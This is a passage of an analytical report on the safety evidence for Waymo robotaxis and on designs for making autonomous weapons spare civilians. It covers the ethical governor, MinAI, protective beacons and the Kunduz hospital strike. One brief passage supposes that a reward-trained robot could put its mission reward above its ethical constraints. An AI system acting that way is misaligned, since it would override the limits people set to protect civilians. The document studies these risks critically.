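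Waymo's cars therefore appear to have killed no pedestrians in those miles. A simple piece of statistics, the rule of three, shows how much this proves. If the true death rate is *r* per mile, the chance of seeing no deaths in *n* miles is roughly $e^{-rn}$. A rate high enough to make that chance only 5% is about the highest that remains believable after a clean record:

$$e^{-rn} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad r = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

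With *n* at 271 million, the upper limit is about 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, used the same reasoning in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American roads then had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was at least that safe. This would take a hundred test cars about twelve and a half years, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour. Waymo had driven about 271 million miles by June. According to Waymo's *From the road* (2026), its cars drive over 4 million miles a week, so they must have passed 275 million soon afterwards.

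However, Waymo has not met the RAND test. The national rate counts every death, whoever caused it, so the two people who died in the rear-end crashes belong in Waymo's count. If both crashes fall within the 271 million miles, as seems likely, the upper limit rises to about 2.3 deaths per 100 million miles, roughly twice the rate in the RAND calculation. This comparison is somewhat unfair to Waymo, because the national figures count a death in a two-car collision only once, even though both cars were involved. A fleet of ordinary human-driven cars would therefore also have more deaths than the national rate suggests.

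For pedestrians alone, the clean record is even weaker evidence. About 7,500 pedestrians died on American roads in 2022, when Americans drove some 3.2 trillion miles. At that rate, human drivers would be expected to kill about 0.6 pedestrians in 271 million miles, and would have a slightly better than even chance of killing none. The expected number is probably higher on busy city streets, but the record is still too short to support much of a conclusion. A fleet would need to drive about 1.3 billion miles without a pedestrian death to show that it was no worse than the national average. At 4 million miles a week, Waymo would reach that total in about five years. Showing that its cars were ten times safer than the average would take about 13 billion such miles.

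The evidence that Waymo's cars avoid killing pedestrians therefore comes mostly from the injury figures. The inference is reasonable, because a car that hits fewer people, and hits them more slowly, should kill fewer of them. Waymo's researchers have also simulated real fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. Their software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

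But the inference assumes that the rare failures that kill people resemble the more common ones that cause minor injuries. A system could brake promptly for almost everyone and still have a design flaw that makes it barely brake for a certain kind of person in a certain kind of place. Years of ordinary driving might not expose the flaw. The first death of a pedestrian struck by a self-driving car happened in roughly this way.

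### Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. A Volvo that Uber was using to test its driving software hit her at 39 mph and killed her. The software was in control, but the car was not yet fully automated because it relied on an operator in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over if necessary.

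The NTSB's final report, published in 2019, reconstructed what the software had done:

| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds | Radar detects Herzberg, and the system labels her a vehicle |
| 5.2 seconds | Lidar detects her, and the system labels her "other" and treats her as stationary |
| 4.2 to 2.7 seconds | The label changes back and forth between "vehicle" and "other" |
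| 2.6 seconds | The system labels her a bicycle, but does not predict that she will enter the car's path |
| 1.5 seconds | The label returns to "other", and the system plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 seconds | The system labels her a bicycle again, now directly in the car's path, and a one-second delay begins |
| 0.2 seconds | The delay ends, a warning sounds and the car starts to slow |

The sensors detected Herzberg more than five seconds before the car reached her, when it was travelling at about 44 mph and could have stopped in less than half the distance. But the software failed to identify her correctly or predict her path. Uber's engineers had not designed it to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. It also discarded an object's history whenever the object's label changed, so each time it reclassified Herzberg, it lost the record of her steady movement across the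 road.

Uber's engineers built in the one-second delay because they worried that the car would brake hard for things that weren't there. When the system detected an emergency, it used that second to check the hazard and give the operator time to act. The engineers had also decided that the car should not brake at full strength if that would soften a crash but not prevent it. By rough arithmetic, full braking 1.2 seconds before impact would have cut the speed at which the car hit her to under 20 mph. Uber had switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted automatic emergency brake whenever its own software was driving, to keep the two systems from interfering with each other.

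This left the operator as the last safeguard, and she was watching a television programme on her phone. The NTSB concluded that her failure to monitor the road was the probable cause of the crash and that Uber's poor safety culture contributed.

The system never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian and had no other way to detect that a life was at risk, so it would be wrong to say that the car disregarded her life. A person who sees an unfamiliar shape moving across a dark road will usually slow down before knowing what it is. Engineers can program this caution too, by making the car brake for any large object that might cross its path, but somebody has to think of it first. Uber had assumed that people cross where they are supposed to, so the car's safeguards did not cover someone who crossed elsewhere.

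### Santa Monica, 2026

The Waymo that hit the nine-year-old girl in Santa Monica did far better, and she had minor injuries. She is presumably one of the seven pedestrians in Waymo's figures.

*Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports Waymo's argument that the crash showed the benefit of its technology. By Waymo's figures, its car hit the child at under 6 mph, while an attentive human driver was predicted to do so at 14 mph. That difference matters because a car carries more than five times as much energy at the higher speed, but it comes from a small difference in timing. If both drivers brake equally hard, at the 7 m/s² of the earlier example, Waymo's car started braking about 0.3 seconds sooner than the imagined human.

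The comparison also depends on the imagined human driver. In its research, Waymo uses a driver it calls "non-impaired with eyes on the conflict", meaning someone sober who is already looking at the danger. This is a higher standard than the crash benchmark, which includes drunk drivers and people using their phones. Waymo describes the model behind its claim as peer-reviewed, but that doesn't mean anyone independent has checked how the company applied it to this crash.

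The model also leaves out how fast a careful driver would have approached, and there were good reasons to go slowly. According to the NTSB, the car had just dropped off a passenger at the stop sign in front of the school before it turned the corner into the street where it hit the girl. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) adds that a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby.

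NHTSA is also investigating what the car did after the impact and how Waymo intends its cars to behave around schools at drop-off and pick-up times, including whether they keep to posted speed limits. Neither NHTSA nor the NTSB has announced a finding.

Waymo's engineers had plainly foreseen children running out from behind parked cars, and the company says that pedestrians regularly appear this way. They had prepared the car to react to a visible child, but it is unclear how far they had prepared it to slow down where a child might be hidden. The injury statistics can't answer this, because they record outcomes but not how much those outcomes depended on luck.

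### The stopped school buses

American school buses have flashing red lights and a stop sign on a folding arm. While a bus is loading or unloading children, the law requires other drivers to stop and wait even if they can't see a child, because a small child walking around the front of the bus is hidden until the last moment.

In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars began to break this law by slowing or stopping for a school bus and then driving past it while its stop arm was still out. NHTSA opened an investigation in October after an incident in Georgia. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week at the time, so NHTSA reasoned that they had very probably done the same thing before.

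In Austin, Texas, the school district found 19 cases of self-driving cars illegally passing its school buses, many of them recorded by cameras on the buses. In one case, according to a district letter quoted by Michigan Public (2025), the car drove past moments after a student had crossed in front of it, "while the student was still in the road". Schools in Atlanta recorded six more violations.

Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covers a recall of 3,067 vehicles. The company had designed its cars not to get in the way of priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. This feature caused no trouble with school buses until August 2025, when a software release changed how the cars predicted other road users' actions. After that, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and in Waymo's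 words, the system then "reasoned that it should proceed".

Each part of this design makes sense by itself. Letting a bus through is considerate, and better predictions should make a car safer. Engineers had given the cars a rule for stopped school buses, which protects children. They had not foreseen that improving one part of the software would let a courtesy rule override it, and the tests before the release didn't reveal the problem. Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September, and engineers traced the cause in October, after such events had become more frequent.

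Waymo updated every affected car between 5 and 17 November and filed the recall in December. It told regulators that no collision had occurred, and that a car passing a bus could still use its full set of sensors to detect and avoid pedestrians. That may well be true, but the law is meant to leave a safety margin in case a child is seen too late.

Waymo also believed that its cars now did better around school buses than human drivers, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Austin's school district reported five more incidents in November 2025, after Waymo said it had updated its software. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road at pick-up and drop-off times, and Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, wrote to the company to ask whether it would. By January 2026, the district had counted 23 violations and was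 repeating its request, Education Week (2026) reported.

One of the later cases had a different cause. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo with no passengers approached a school bus that was picking up children in Austin and was the first vehicle to stop. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a remote assistant, a Waymo worker in Michigan who helps the software with unclear situations. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the bus's stop arms were still out.

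Five human drivers passed the same bus during the same stop, which gives some support to Waymo's claim that people are no better. But it is hard to say whose restraint failed, because the car had stopped, as the law requires, and would presumably have stayed stopped if the person at a screen had given it the right answer. Waymo's designers had planned for the software to be uncertain, but had not planned well enough for that person to be wrong.

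Later in 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall has fixed the defect, for 2,895 vehicles. The agency said it did so because most of the reported incidents had happened after the date of the remedy, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" and had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

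This is encouraging, although a citation requires someone to record the violation and report it, and schools close for much of the summer. Nobody has reported a collision in any of these incidents, so they don't appear in the injury figures. Waymo's cars could drive past every stopped school bus in Austin and keep their excellent injury record as long as they didn't hit a child.

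## How is a weapon programmed to spare civilians?

Waymo's engineers had given their cars a rule for stopped school buses, but another part of the software overrode it. The best-known design for restraining weapons guards against this by putting the prohibitions in a separate component, which checks every attack just before the weapon fires. Arkin calls this component an "ethical governor". He built a prototype in 2009 with US Army funding, alongside his Georgia Tech colleagues Patrick Ulam and Brittany Duncan.

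Other researchers have proposed simpler checks, reviews of the whole mission plan, and hospital emblems that sensors can read. These designs all depend on the weapon receiving the right information in time. In October 2015, the crew of an American aircraft over the Afghan city of Kunduz did not receive that information and destroyed a hospital.

### The ethical governor

Arkin named the ethical governor after the governor on a steam engine, which keeps the engine running within safe limits. In an autonomous weapon, the ordinary control software finds targets and proposes attacks. The governor sits between this software and the weapon's controls. It can allow a proposed attack, change how the weapon carries it out, or block it. Waymo's validation layer sits similarly between the planner and the brakes in a driverless car.

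The governor was one of four components that Arkin planned, and the only one that could stop an attack the robot had already selected. According to *Ronald C. Arkin*, Park's summary of Arkin's 2009 book, another component would limit which attacks the robot could propose. An "ethical adaptor" would review the robot's actions afterwards and update its constraints, and a "responsibility advisor" would make it possible to hold a person responsible if the robot acted unethically.

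People write the governor's constraints in advance, each as either a prohibition or an obligation. Most prohibitions come from the laws of war. Obligations come from the rules of engagement, which are a force's orders about when it may or must attack on a particular mission. These orders can also add prohibitions, such as a ban on attacking outside a marked zone. The software stores the laws of war in long-term memory, which nobody can change without "two-key" permission, and the rules of engagement in short-term memory.

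One of the prototype's constraints protects cultural landmarks:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Type | Prohibition |
| Origin | Laws of war |
| Brief description | Cultural proximity prohibition |
| Full description | Bars attacks on cultural property, including buildings dedicated to religion, art or science |
| Status | Active |
| Logical form | TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark |

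The descriptions are there so that an operator can find out why the governor blocked an attack, and they do not affect whether the robot fires. The robot may not fire if the logical form is true. It is true when the robot has identified its target and the target is close to a cultural landmark. The logical form does not represent why a mosque or a museum matters. People decided that such places matter and how close to them a target must be for the robot to hold fire.

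To apply this constraint, the governor needs data on whether a landmark is nearby. Another part of the software converts data from the sensors, the map and the mission orders into short statements, such as "target within kill zone" or "target near a medical facility". If neither the map nor the sensors indicate a landmark, the software produces no statement about one, and the prohibition doesn't apply.

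When the robot proposes an attack, the software goes through these steps:

1. It confirms that people have authorised lethal force and accepted responsibility for it, and that the attack is militarily necessary.
2. It compares the robot's certainty about the target with a threshold that people set before the mission. If the robot classifies a figure as a combatant with a certainty of 0.8 and the threshold is 0.9, it may not fire, though it could move to get a better view.
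3. It tests every active prohibition. If any of them applies, the governor blocks the attack.
4. It tests the obligations. If none of them applies, the governor blocks the attack.
5. It searches for a weapon and a firing position that limit the harm to civilians. If nothing acceptable turns up, the governor blocks the attack.

Steps 2 to 4 amount to one condition:

$$\text{may fire} \iff (\lambda \ge \tau)\ \text{and}\ (\text{no } c \in C_F \text{ is true})\ \text{and}\ (\text{some } c \in C_O \text{ is true})$$

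Here *λ* is the robot's certainty about the target, *τ* is the threshold, *C_F* is the set of active prohibitions and *C_O* is the set of active obligations.

Because the governor tests the prohibitions first, no obligation can outweigh them. A robot ordered to destroy every enemy tank still may not fire on one parked beside a protected hospital. The prohibitions are therefore hard constraints, like the ones Gerdes and Thornton proposed for cars. The governor also holds fire by default, so a robot may attack a lawful target only if a rule of engagement requires it. If a target has surrendered or is wounded, the software reclassifies the person as a non-combatant and notifies friendly forces to take them prisoner.

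In one respect a weapon is easier to constrain than a moving car, because it can always hold fire. Soldiers who needed its help may die as a result, but the governor never has to break one prohibition to obey another.

The fifth step works more like a weighted sum. For each position from which a weapon could destroy the target, the software estimates building damage and deaths, and keeps the position with the lowest total. It then checks whether that total is acceptable given the target's military importance, which people rate from 1 to 5. The prototype allowed no collateral damage for a target rated 1, low damage for a 2, medium for a 3 or 4 and high for a 5. The team described these limits as purely hypothetical. In a real weapon, somebody would have to decide how many civilian deaths counted as "medium", and the robot would apply that decision to every attack.

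### Two simulated attacks

The team tested the governor in a simulator, on an unmanned plane armed with four Hellfire missiles and two 500-pound guided bombs. They set the plane's control software to attack any enemy it identified, which gave the governor attacks to block.

In one scenario, the plane found enemy soldiers at a funeral. They were inside a zone where the plane had permission to attack, but the cemetery counted as a cultural landmark. The governor blocked the attack and reported which constraint had applied.

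In another, the plane found an enemy convoy with a hospital to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north and a taxi to the south. No prohibition ruled out attacking the convoy, and one of the rules of engagement required it. The software then searched for a place to drop a bomb, rejected positions where the blast would have damaged the hospital or the apartment building, and found one that spared both. The people in the taxi might still have been killed, but the governor allowed the attack because the convoy's rating permitted a low level of collateral damage.

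The governor worked as designed in both cases, which in the second meant approving an attack that might kill a taxi driver and his passengers. A governor that follows the rule of proportionality keeps civilian deaths within limits that people have set, which are sometimes above zero.

Another weakness of the search is that it starts with the most effective weapon and tries a weaker one only if the stronger one has no acceptable position. In the prototype's invented figures, a bomb had a 90% chance of destroying a small convoy and could hurt civilians up to 2,000 feet (610 metres) away. A Hellfire had only a 20% chance but could hurt civilians only within 20 feet. If the four missiles' chances were independent, firing all of them would have had a 59% chance of success and might well have spared the taxi. The software never tested this option because it had already found an acceptable position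 for the bomb. Skipping it seems to fall short of what the rule of precaution requires, even if a commander could argue that 59% is a poor substitute for 90%, because the software never made that comparison.

The simulation tested the governor's logic but not the accuracy of its information. The team had marked the cemetery and the hospital on the map, and the simulated plane identified its enemies correctly. Arkin and his colleagues acknowledged that they were assuming robots would one day identify targets accurately in the confusion of war. Park likewise notes that Arkin started by assuming all the other necessary technology already existed. A governor with perfect logic will still allow an attack on a wedding if the sensors classify the guests as soldiers with enough certainty.

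People can also switch off the governor's constraints. Each constraint has an "active" setting, which lets commanders load the right rules for a mission and lets an operator override a rule. An army would probably insist on this, since the software could block an attack by mistake. But it means the constraints limit the robot only as long as the people in charge leave them on.

In comments published with Park's summary, the human rights lawyer Sarah Knuckey wrote that lawyers might find Arkin's hopes of programming the laws of war too optimistic, because they had spent a decade arguing about what terms such as "distinction" mean in practice. Philip Alston, also a human rights lawyer, thought that reducing those laws to formulae was much harder than Arkin's work suggested. He added that the military's funding of the research had helped ease the consciences of people who wanted to minimise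 their own side's casualties and maximise the enemy's.

### A weapon that can only hold back

Galliott and Scholz share some of these doubts about programming all the laws of war. They call Arkin's governor "maximally-just" because it is meant to cover everything that ethics permits or requires, including proportionate harm. They think more complicated rules create more opportunities for fatal errors, especially when interests conflict. They prefer a "minimally-just" design called MinAI, which covers only what is clearly forbidden.

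With MinAI, people choose the target as they do now. The weapon contains a short list of things it must not hit: protected symbols such as the red cross, protected sites, and people who are surrendering or otherwise hors de combat (out of the fight). If it unexpectedly detects one of these in the target area, it overrides the order and breaks off the attack. The missile that turns away from a marked hospital is an example.

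The design's main advantage is that its mistakes are less dangerous. If the missile fails to detect a red cross, it does what an ordinary missile would have done. If it detects a cross that isn't there, the attackers lose a chance to hit their target. Arkin's governor controls a robot that finds its own targets, so a mistake can kill people whom no human had chosen to attack. MinAI can't pick a new target, but a missile that breaks off its attack still needs somewhere safe to come down.

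Another, indirect risk is that commanders will check targets less carefully if they expect the missile to catch their mistakes. Galliott and Scholz worry that operators of more complicated systems could lose their skill at making moral decisions. To some extent, the same could happen to operators of their own system.

One objection is that enemies would paint red crosses on their ammunition stores. Galliott and Scholz reply that this is perfidy, a breach of the laws of war that abuses the enemy's trust in legal protection. The fake crosses would also draw attention, because the Red Cross knows where its facilities are. An army could check a suspicious symbol against the organisation's records and search for others from the air. Most importantly, MinAI responds only to protected objects that the attackers did not expect. If they already know that the cross on a warehouse is fake, they can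 account for that before launch, and the missile will ignore it. The weapon would also keep a log for later review.

This answer works well for a fake that the attackers have already discovered. A new fake would still protect the warehouse until somebody checked it, which may be acceptable if real hospitals are spared. But the answer also brings back the override. If commanders can set a missile to ignore a cross they believe is fake, a hospital's safety depends on their judging correctly.

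An enemy might also try to fool the software itself. Galliott and Scholz described an experiment in which researchers added marks resembling ordinary wear to stop signs, and an image classifier labelled every one as a 45 mph speed limit sign. Someone might use the same trick to hide a red cross from a missile while leaving it visible to people, or to create one that only the missile could detect. Other researchers repeated the stop sign test with software that first had to find the sign in a wider scene, and the software recognised the sign every time. Galliott and Scholz found it hard to imagine a trick that would work at every angle, distance and light level, but they wanted more research. They also proposed sharing the code and training images worldwide so that everyone could test them.

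Some items on MinAI's list are also harder to recognise than others. Surrender is much harder than a painted cross, because a frightened soldier who wants to surrender might drop his rifle, lie still or run away, and soldiers who are still fighting do these things too. Galliott and Scholz accept that the items vary in difficulty and suggest that beacons could signal surrender, but few soldiers who suddenly decide to give up will be carrying one.

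### Rules in the mission plan

Arkin's governor and MinAI both act at the last moment. Researchers at the US Naval Postgraduate School have instead worked on putting constraints into the plan for a whole mission, so that people can check the plan before a robot sets out. *Doctrine and Ethics Compliant Autonomy Using An Ontological Framework* (Brutzman, Blais and colleagues, 2022) describes robot software organised like the crew of a ship. The lowest level carries out simple commands, such as turning the rudder. The middle level handles tasks such as searching an area. The top level runs the mission, as a captain would, and most of the ethical rules belong there.

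The plan at this level is a chart of goals, such as searching an area and then taking a sample. Each goal can have three exits. The robot takes the "succeed" exit when it has reached the goal, the "fail" exit when it can no longer reach it, and the "constraint" exit when it detects that continuing would break a rule. Brutzman and colleagues separated "fail" from "constraint" because they often need different responses. A drone with a dead engine should abort its mission, but one that finds a fishing boat beside its target might need to move away and ask for instructions. A constraint can also require the robot to consult a human commander before it uses lethal force.

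Because the plan has a strict logical form, software can test it before launch. It can check that each vehicle can carry out its goals, that no possible course of the mission breaks a constraint, and that at least one course could succeed. The plan also lists which kinds of violation each vehicle can recognise, so planners could find out beforehand if a drone being sent to a town with a hospital cannot detect hospital emblems.

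Brutzman and colleagues gave another reason for preferring strict rules. A robot that learns from numerical rewards might give more weight to the reward for completing its mission than to the reward for behaving ethically, and it is hard to prove that this will never happen. A fixed constraint in the plan avoids this problem because there are no rewards to compare.

However, this proof has the same gap as Arkin's simulation. Brutzman and colleagues assumed that the robot can interpret a situation well enough to recognise when it is about to break a rule. The software can prove that a drone will break off if it recognises a hospital, but not that it will recognise one.

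### Emblems that sensors can read

Hospitals could be made easier for weapons to recognise. Current emblems are designed for human eyes in daylight. *A next generation protective emblem*, a paper on research funded by the German defence ministry, gives the example of two nearly identical British armoured vehicles, one for engineers and one for medics. Only a few small emblems distinguish them, and a missile with a low-resolution or heat-sensing camera could easily miss these.

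The researchers proposed that a protected building should identify itself in several steps:

1. The hospital constantly broadcasts a radar signal with its position and a secret code.
2. An approaching weapon picks up the signal and works out its own position by satellite navigation.
3. The weapon contacts a database to check that a protected building is registered at that position and that the code is genuine.
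4. The weapon sends a radio signal to an electronic tag in the building and waits for a reply.
5. If the reply arrives, the weapon breaks off its attack and leaves the area.

The beacon might give as much as 30 seconds' warning, which could also help people get out of the building. Combining several checks would make the emblem hard to fake, and the issuing body could revoke a code that someone misused. But the checks need a working connection to the database. The researchers suggested that a person could step in when a signal was missing. They also pointed out that misuse would be hard to document, because nobody can photograph a radar signal. A beacon also helps only against attackers who want to spare hospitals, and it would reveal the hospitals' exact location to an army that bombs them on purpose.

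People are harder to mark than buildings. One suggestion was to put a radio tag in every weapon that a soldier can carry, so that autonomous weapons would treat anyone without a tag as protected. Every manufacturer would have to cooperate, and armies would have to tag all the weapons they already own. Even then, a soldier could gain that protection by removing the tag from his rifle.

The other suggestion was to train software to recognise wounded or surrendering people from their posture and body heat, using real combat videos, video games and films. The researchers illustrated the difficulty with drone footage of soldiers, some wounded and others lying in ambush. The two groups can look very similar from above, but the law protects only the wounded.

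### Kunduz, 2015

At 2:08 a.m. on 3 October 2015, an American AC-130U gunship opened fire on a hospital in Kunduz run by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF). It fired 211 rounds over half an hour. U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *Investigation Report of the Airstrike on the Medecins Sans Frontieres* (2016) counted 30 deaths, but Doctors Without Borders (2016), MSF's American branch, counted 42, including 14 MSF staff.

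The gunship had a human crew who didn't know they were attacking a hospital. They were supporting American and Afghan soldiers who had been fighting the Taliban in the city for days. The intended target was a compound about 400 metres away that Afghan forces planned to clear. According to The Intercept's *Pentagon Denies War Crimes Allegations in Kunduz Hospital Killings* (2016), the military found that nobody had been shooting from the hospital.

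Don Howard, a philosopher at the University of Notre Dame, thinks Arkin's software would have prevented the attack. In *In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Systems*, he compares Kunduz with the simulated funeral and claims that an autonomous drone with Arkin's design "simply would not have fired at the hospital", though a human might have overridden it. His reasons are that the drone's rules would typically include the coordinates of hospitals and other protected places, and that the drone could not fire at a building displaying a red cross or red crescent. He thinks these symbols are easy to recognise because they are usually large, high-contrast and placed on roofs.

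The official inquiry shows that neither safeguard would have worked with the information on board the gunship that night.

The military had the hospital's coordinates. It had put the hospital on its No-Strike List, a database of places its forces must not attack, almost a year earlier. When the fighting began, MSF sent the location again, and at least 35 people in the chain of command received it by email. But the gunship took off 69 minutes early because soldiers on the ground urgently needed support. The crew had no charts showing protected sites, and nobody had loaded No-Strike data for Kunduz into the aircraft's guidance systems. An officer emailed the location to the crew that evening, but the aircraft's data link failed on the way to Kunduz and the message never arrived. Nobody at headquarters confirmed that the crew had received it or tried to pass it on by radio.

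Howard's other safeguard fails too. U.S. Central Command's *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan* states that the hospital had no recognised emblem that the crew could readily see at night. Nothing in the same files or a similar view would have triggered a drone's prohibition on attacking hospitals. Arkin's governor can also receive outside intelligence over a military network, but the data link's failure might have cut that off.

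Howard could reply that a properly designed drone would always carry the full No-Strike List. Engineers could also program the drone not to fire anywhere it has no list for. Either measure would probably have saved the hospital. But Arkin's published steps don't include a check for missing data, and a rule against firing without a list would sometimes leave soldiers without air support when they badly needed it. Howard's claim is therefore true only if someone prepares the drone better than the military prepared the gunship.

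A stronger argument in his favour depends on how the crew chose the target. The soldiers had given them the correct coordinates for the intended compound. But the crew had moved their aircraft further away to avoid a threat from the ground, and from there their sensors pointed to an empty field. They looked for the nearest large compound, found the hospital, and asked the controller, a soldier on the ground who directs air strikes by radio, whether it was the target. He checked with his commander, who asked the Afghans, and then told the crew it was. None of the soldiers could see either compound.

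Later, when the gunship was directly overhead, a sensor operator entered the coordinates again, and they led to the correct compound. He told the crew that he wanted to be completely sure before they declared anyone hostile. The navigator answered "Copy", but told the controller only that the coordinates led to an open field, then asked for a description of the target. The controller described a walled compound with several buildings and an arched gate on the north side, which matched the hospital well enough to convince the crew. A machine that followed the coordinates once overhead would have aimed at the right compound.

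A strict certainty threshold might also have helped. The crew could see nine people walking around the hospital but couldn't tell whether they were carrying anything. According to U.S. Forces-Afghanistan, nobody there did anything hostile in the 68 minutes before the attack, and neither the aircraft's commander nor the commander on the ground properly distinguished combatants from civilians. Under a strict threshold, walking between buildings should not have been enough to identify the nine people as combatants. But the controller had told the crew that the Taliban held the compound and that all nine were therefore hostile. If a governor accepted such reports from its own side as evidence, they could have wrongly raised its certainty above the threshold.

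The other designs would have had mixed success. MinAI needs a visible emblem or a stored location, and it would have had neither. A radar beacon on the hospital would have been more useful because its signal would have reached the aircraft directly. Even if the failed data link had stopped the aircraft from checking the beacon's code, an unverified signal from a hospital would have warned the crew. A mission plan like those of Brutzman and colleagues could have turned the sensor operator's doubt into a compulsory question for the commander. But the crew had already asked the controller several questions, and he had answered them confidently without being able to see the target.

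The most useful automated check might have been at headquarters. Less than a minute before firing, the crew radioed the target's coordinates to headquarters, but nobody there acknowledged the message or compared the coordinates with the No-Strike List. MSF staff began calling for help at 2:19, and the military took almost twenty minutes to realise what the gunship was attacking. If someone had entered the coordinates, a program that searched the list could have found the hospital in seconds. The program would not have needed to control a weapon, and headquarters could have used its result to stop most of the attack, even if it came too late to prevent the first shots.

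## Do armed drones spare civilians in practice?

No public record of any weapon compares with Waymo's data on its crashes and mileage. A comparable record would show how many attacks the weapon made, how often it held fire, how many of the people it killed were civilians, and an estimate of how many civilians soldiers would have killed in the same situations.

Armies have a reason to keep secret any data on how a weapon picks and rejects targets, because it would help an enemy evade the weapon. They can also be slow to publish their mistakes. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American war with Iran, US missiles hit a primary school in the city of Minab and killed more than 150 people. More than 120 days later, Associated Press (2026) reported that there was still no final official account. In October, the Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November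 midterms* reported that officials meant to wait until after the elections at the earliest, although the inquiry had been nearly complete for months. By contrast, the NTSB published a preliminary account after a Waymo hit a child in Santa Monica and left her with minor injuries.

Even a full list of attacks would not establish which of the dead were civilians. An army may count a man in ordinary clothes as a fighter, while his family says he was a shopkeeper. Death tolls can differ even when nobody doubts that the victims were protected, as the two tolls for the Kunduz hospital do.

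There is no agreed human benchmark either. Police record road crashes, but nobody keeps similar records of how often soldiers shoot civilians by mistake. Attacks also vary far more than car journeys. A weapon may have killed no civilians because it recognised them and held fire, or because none were nearby.

The evidence therefore comes from a few experiments and from reporting on particular wars.

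### Testing software that labels protected people

Athena AI is an Australian company whose software draws labelled boxes around people and objects in video. *Gunning for an edge* (McLaughlin, 2023) reports that the software can flag a red cross or red crescent and can tell whether people are standing, lying down or holding their hands up as if surrendering. MinAI, the design for a missile that can only call off an attack, is meant to recognise similar things. But Athena's software is a decision-support system, so a person looks at the labels and decides whether to shoot.

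Athena's co-founder, Stephen Bornstein, said in Inside Unmanned Systems' *Eyes at the Edge* that the Defence Science and Technology Group, the Australian defence department's research agency, had assessed the software in an exercise with soldiers who direct air strikes. The scenario included civilians and protected people whose roles changed during the exercise. Bornstein claimed that using Athena led to "both faster and more lawful decisions".

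This account comes from the seller, not the agency. Bornstein didn't say how many soldiers took part, how many mistakes they made with and without the software, or who judged which decisions were lawful. The agency has also developed a method to guide developers in building ethical AI, which calls for clear lines of human responsibility but doesn't test Athena.

Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026) wrote in *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* that there was still no evidence that such labels improve ethical decisions, and ran experiments to test whether they do. The Australian Army funded and published the work, but the views are the researchers' own.

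Their participants were trainee officers, who played a gunner controlling a weapon from 500 metres away. The gunner was protecting colleagues in an area where civilians also carried weapons. Each cadet watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds in which a stranger appeared and produced either a weapon or a harmless object. The cadets could shoot by clicking a mouse, but were ordered to do so only if they positively identified hostile intent. Some clips had no labels, some had correct labels imitating those of software like Athena's, and some had false ones.

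Fifty-four cadets took part in the first round, and the labels made no difference to their decisions. The researchers suspected the clips were too clear for anyone to need help, so they darkened and blurred them and tested 27 other cadets. The share of correct decisions fell from 78% to 69%, but the labels still had no statistically significant effect.

What the stranger was carrying often mattered much more. The researchers' statistical model gives these chances of a correct decision when the label was false and the stranger was in military clothing (first set of clips) or was a woman (second set):

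| Object | Correct decision | Clear footage | Blurred footage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rifle (first set) | Shoot | 94% | 87% |
| Camera (first set) | Hold fire | 32% | 20% |
| Gun (second set) | Shoot | 92% | 96% |
| Phone (second set) | Hold fire | 86% | 74% |

By these figures, the cadets shot the person with the camera about two-thirds of the time when they could see clearly, and four-fifths of the time when they couldn't. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues attributed this to the camera's unusual shape. They also concluded that cadets tended to hesitate before shooting, which is hard to reconcile with the table and seems to come from a chart that sorts decisions by what the cadets did, not by what they should have done. The cadets were overwhelmingly confident even when they were wrong, and more confident with the blurred clips than the clear ones.

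The experiment is weak evidence that labels have no effect. In the blurred version of the first set, removing a false label lowered the estimated probability of a correct decision from 87% to 70%, but there were so few cadets that even a gap this large could be due to chance. About half of the labels were false by design, and many cadets said they stopped trusting the labels after the first mistake. Software that an army bought would probably be more accurate. The researchers suggested repeating the test with labels that are right 80% of the time, under more pressure and in more confusing scenes. An earlier pilot study suggested that labels have some influence.

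### Are soldiers a low bar?

Arkin's case for autonomous weapons begins with how badly people behave in war. Arkin, in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, did not claim that a robot could be perfectly ethical in battle. He claimed only that robots could eventually do better than soldiers, and gave six reasons:

- A robot doesn't need to protect itself, so it can hold fire when it is unsure of a target.
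- Its sensors may become better than human eyes and ears.
- Engineers can build it without fear, anger or a desire for revenge.
- It need not ignore evidence that contradicts what it expects. Arkin cited the American warship *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, partly, it is believed, because its crew made this mistake.
- It can combine information from more sources, faster than a person can.
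- It can watch the soldiers it works with and report their abuses, which might deter them.

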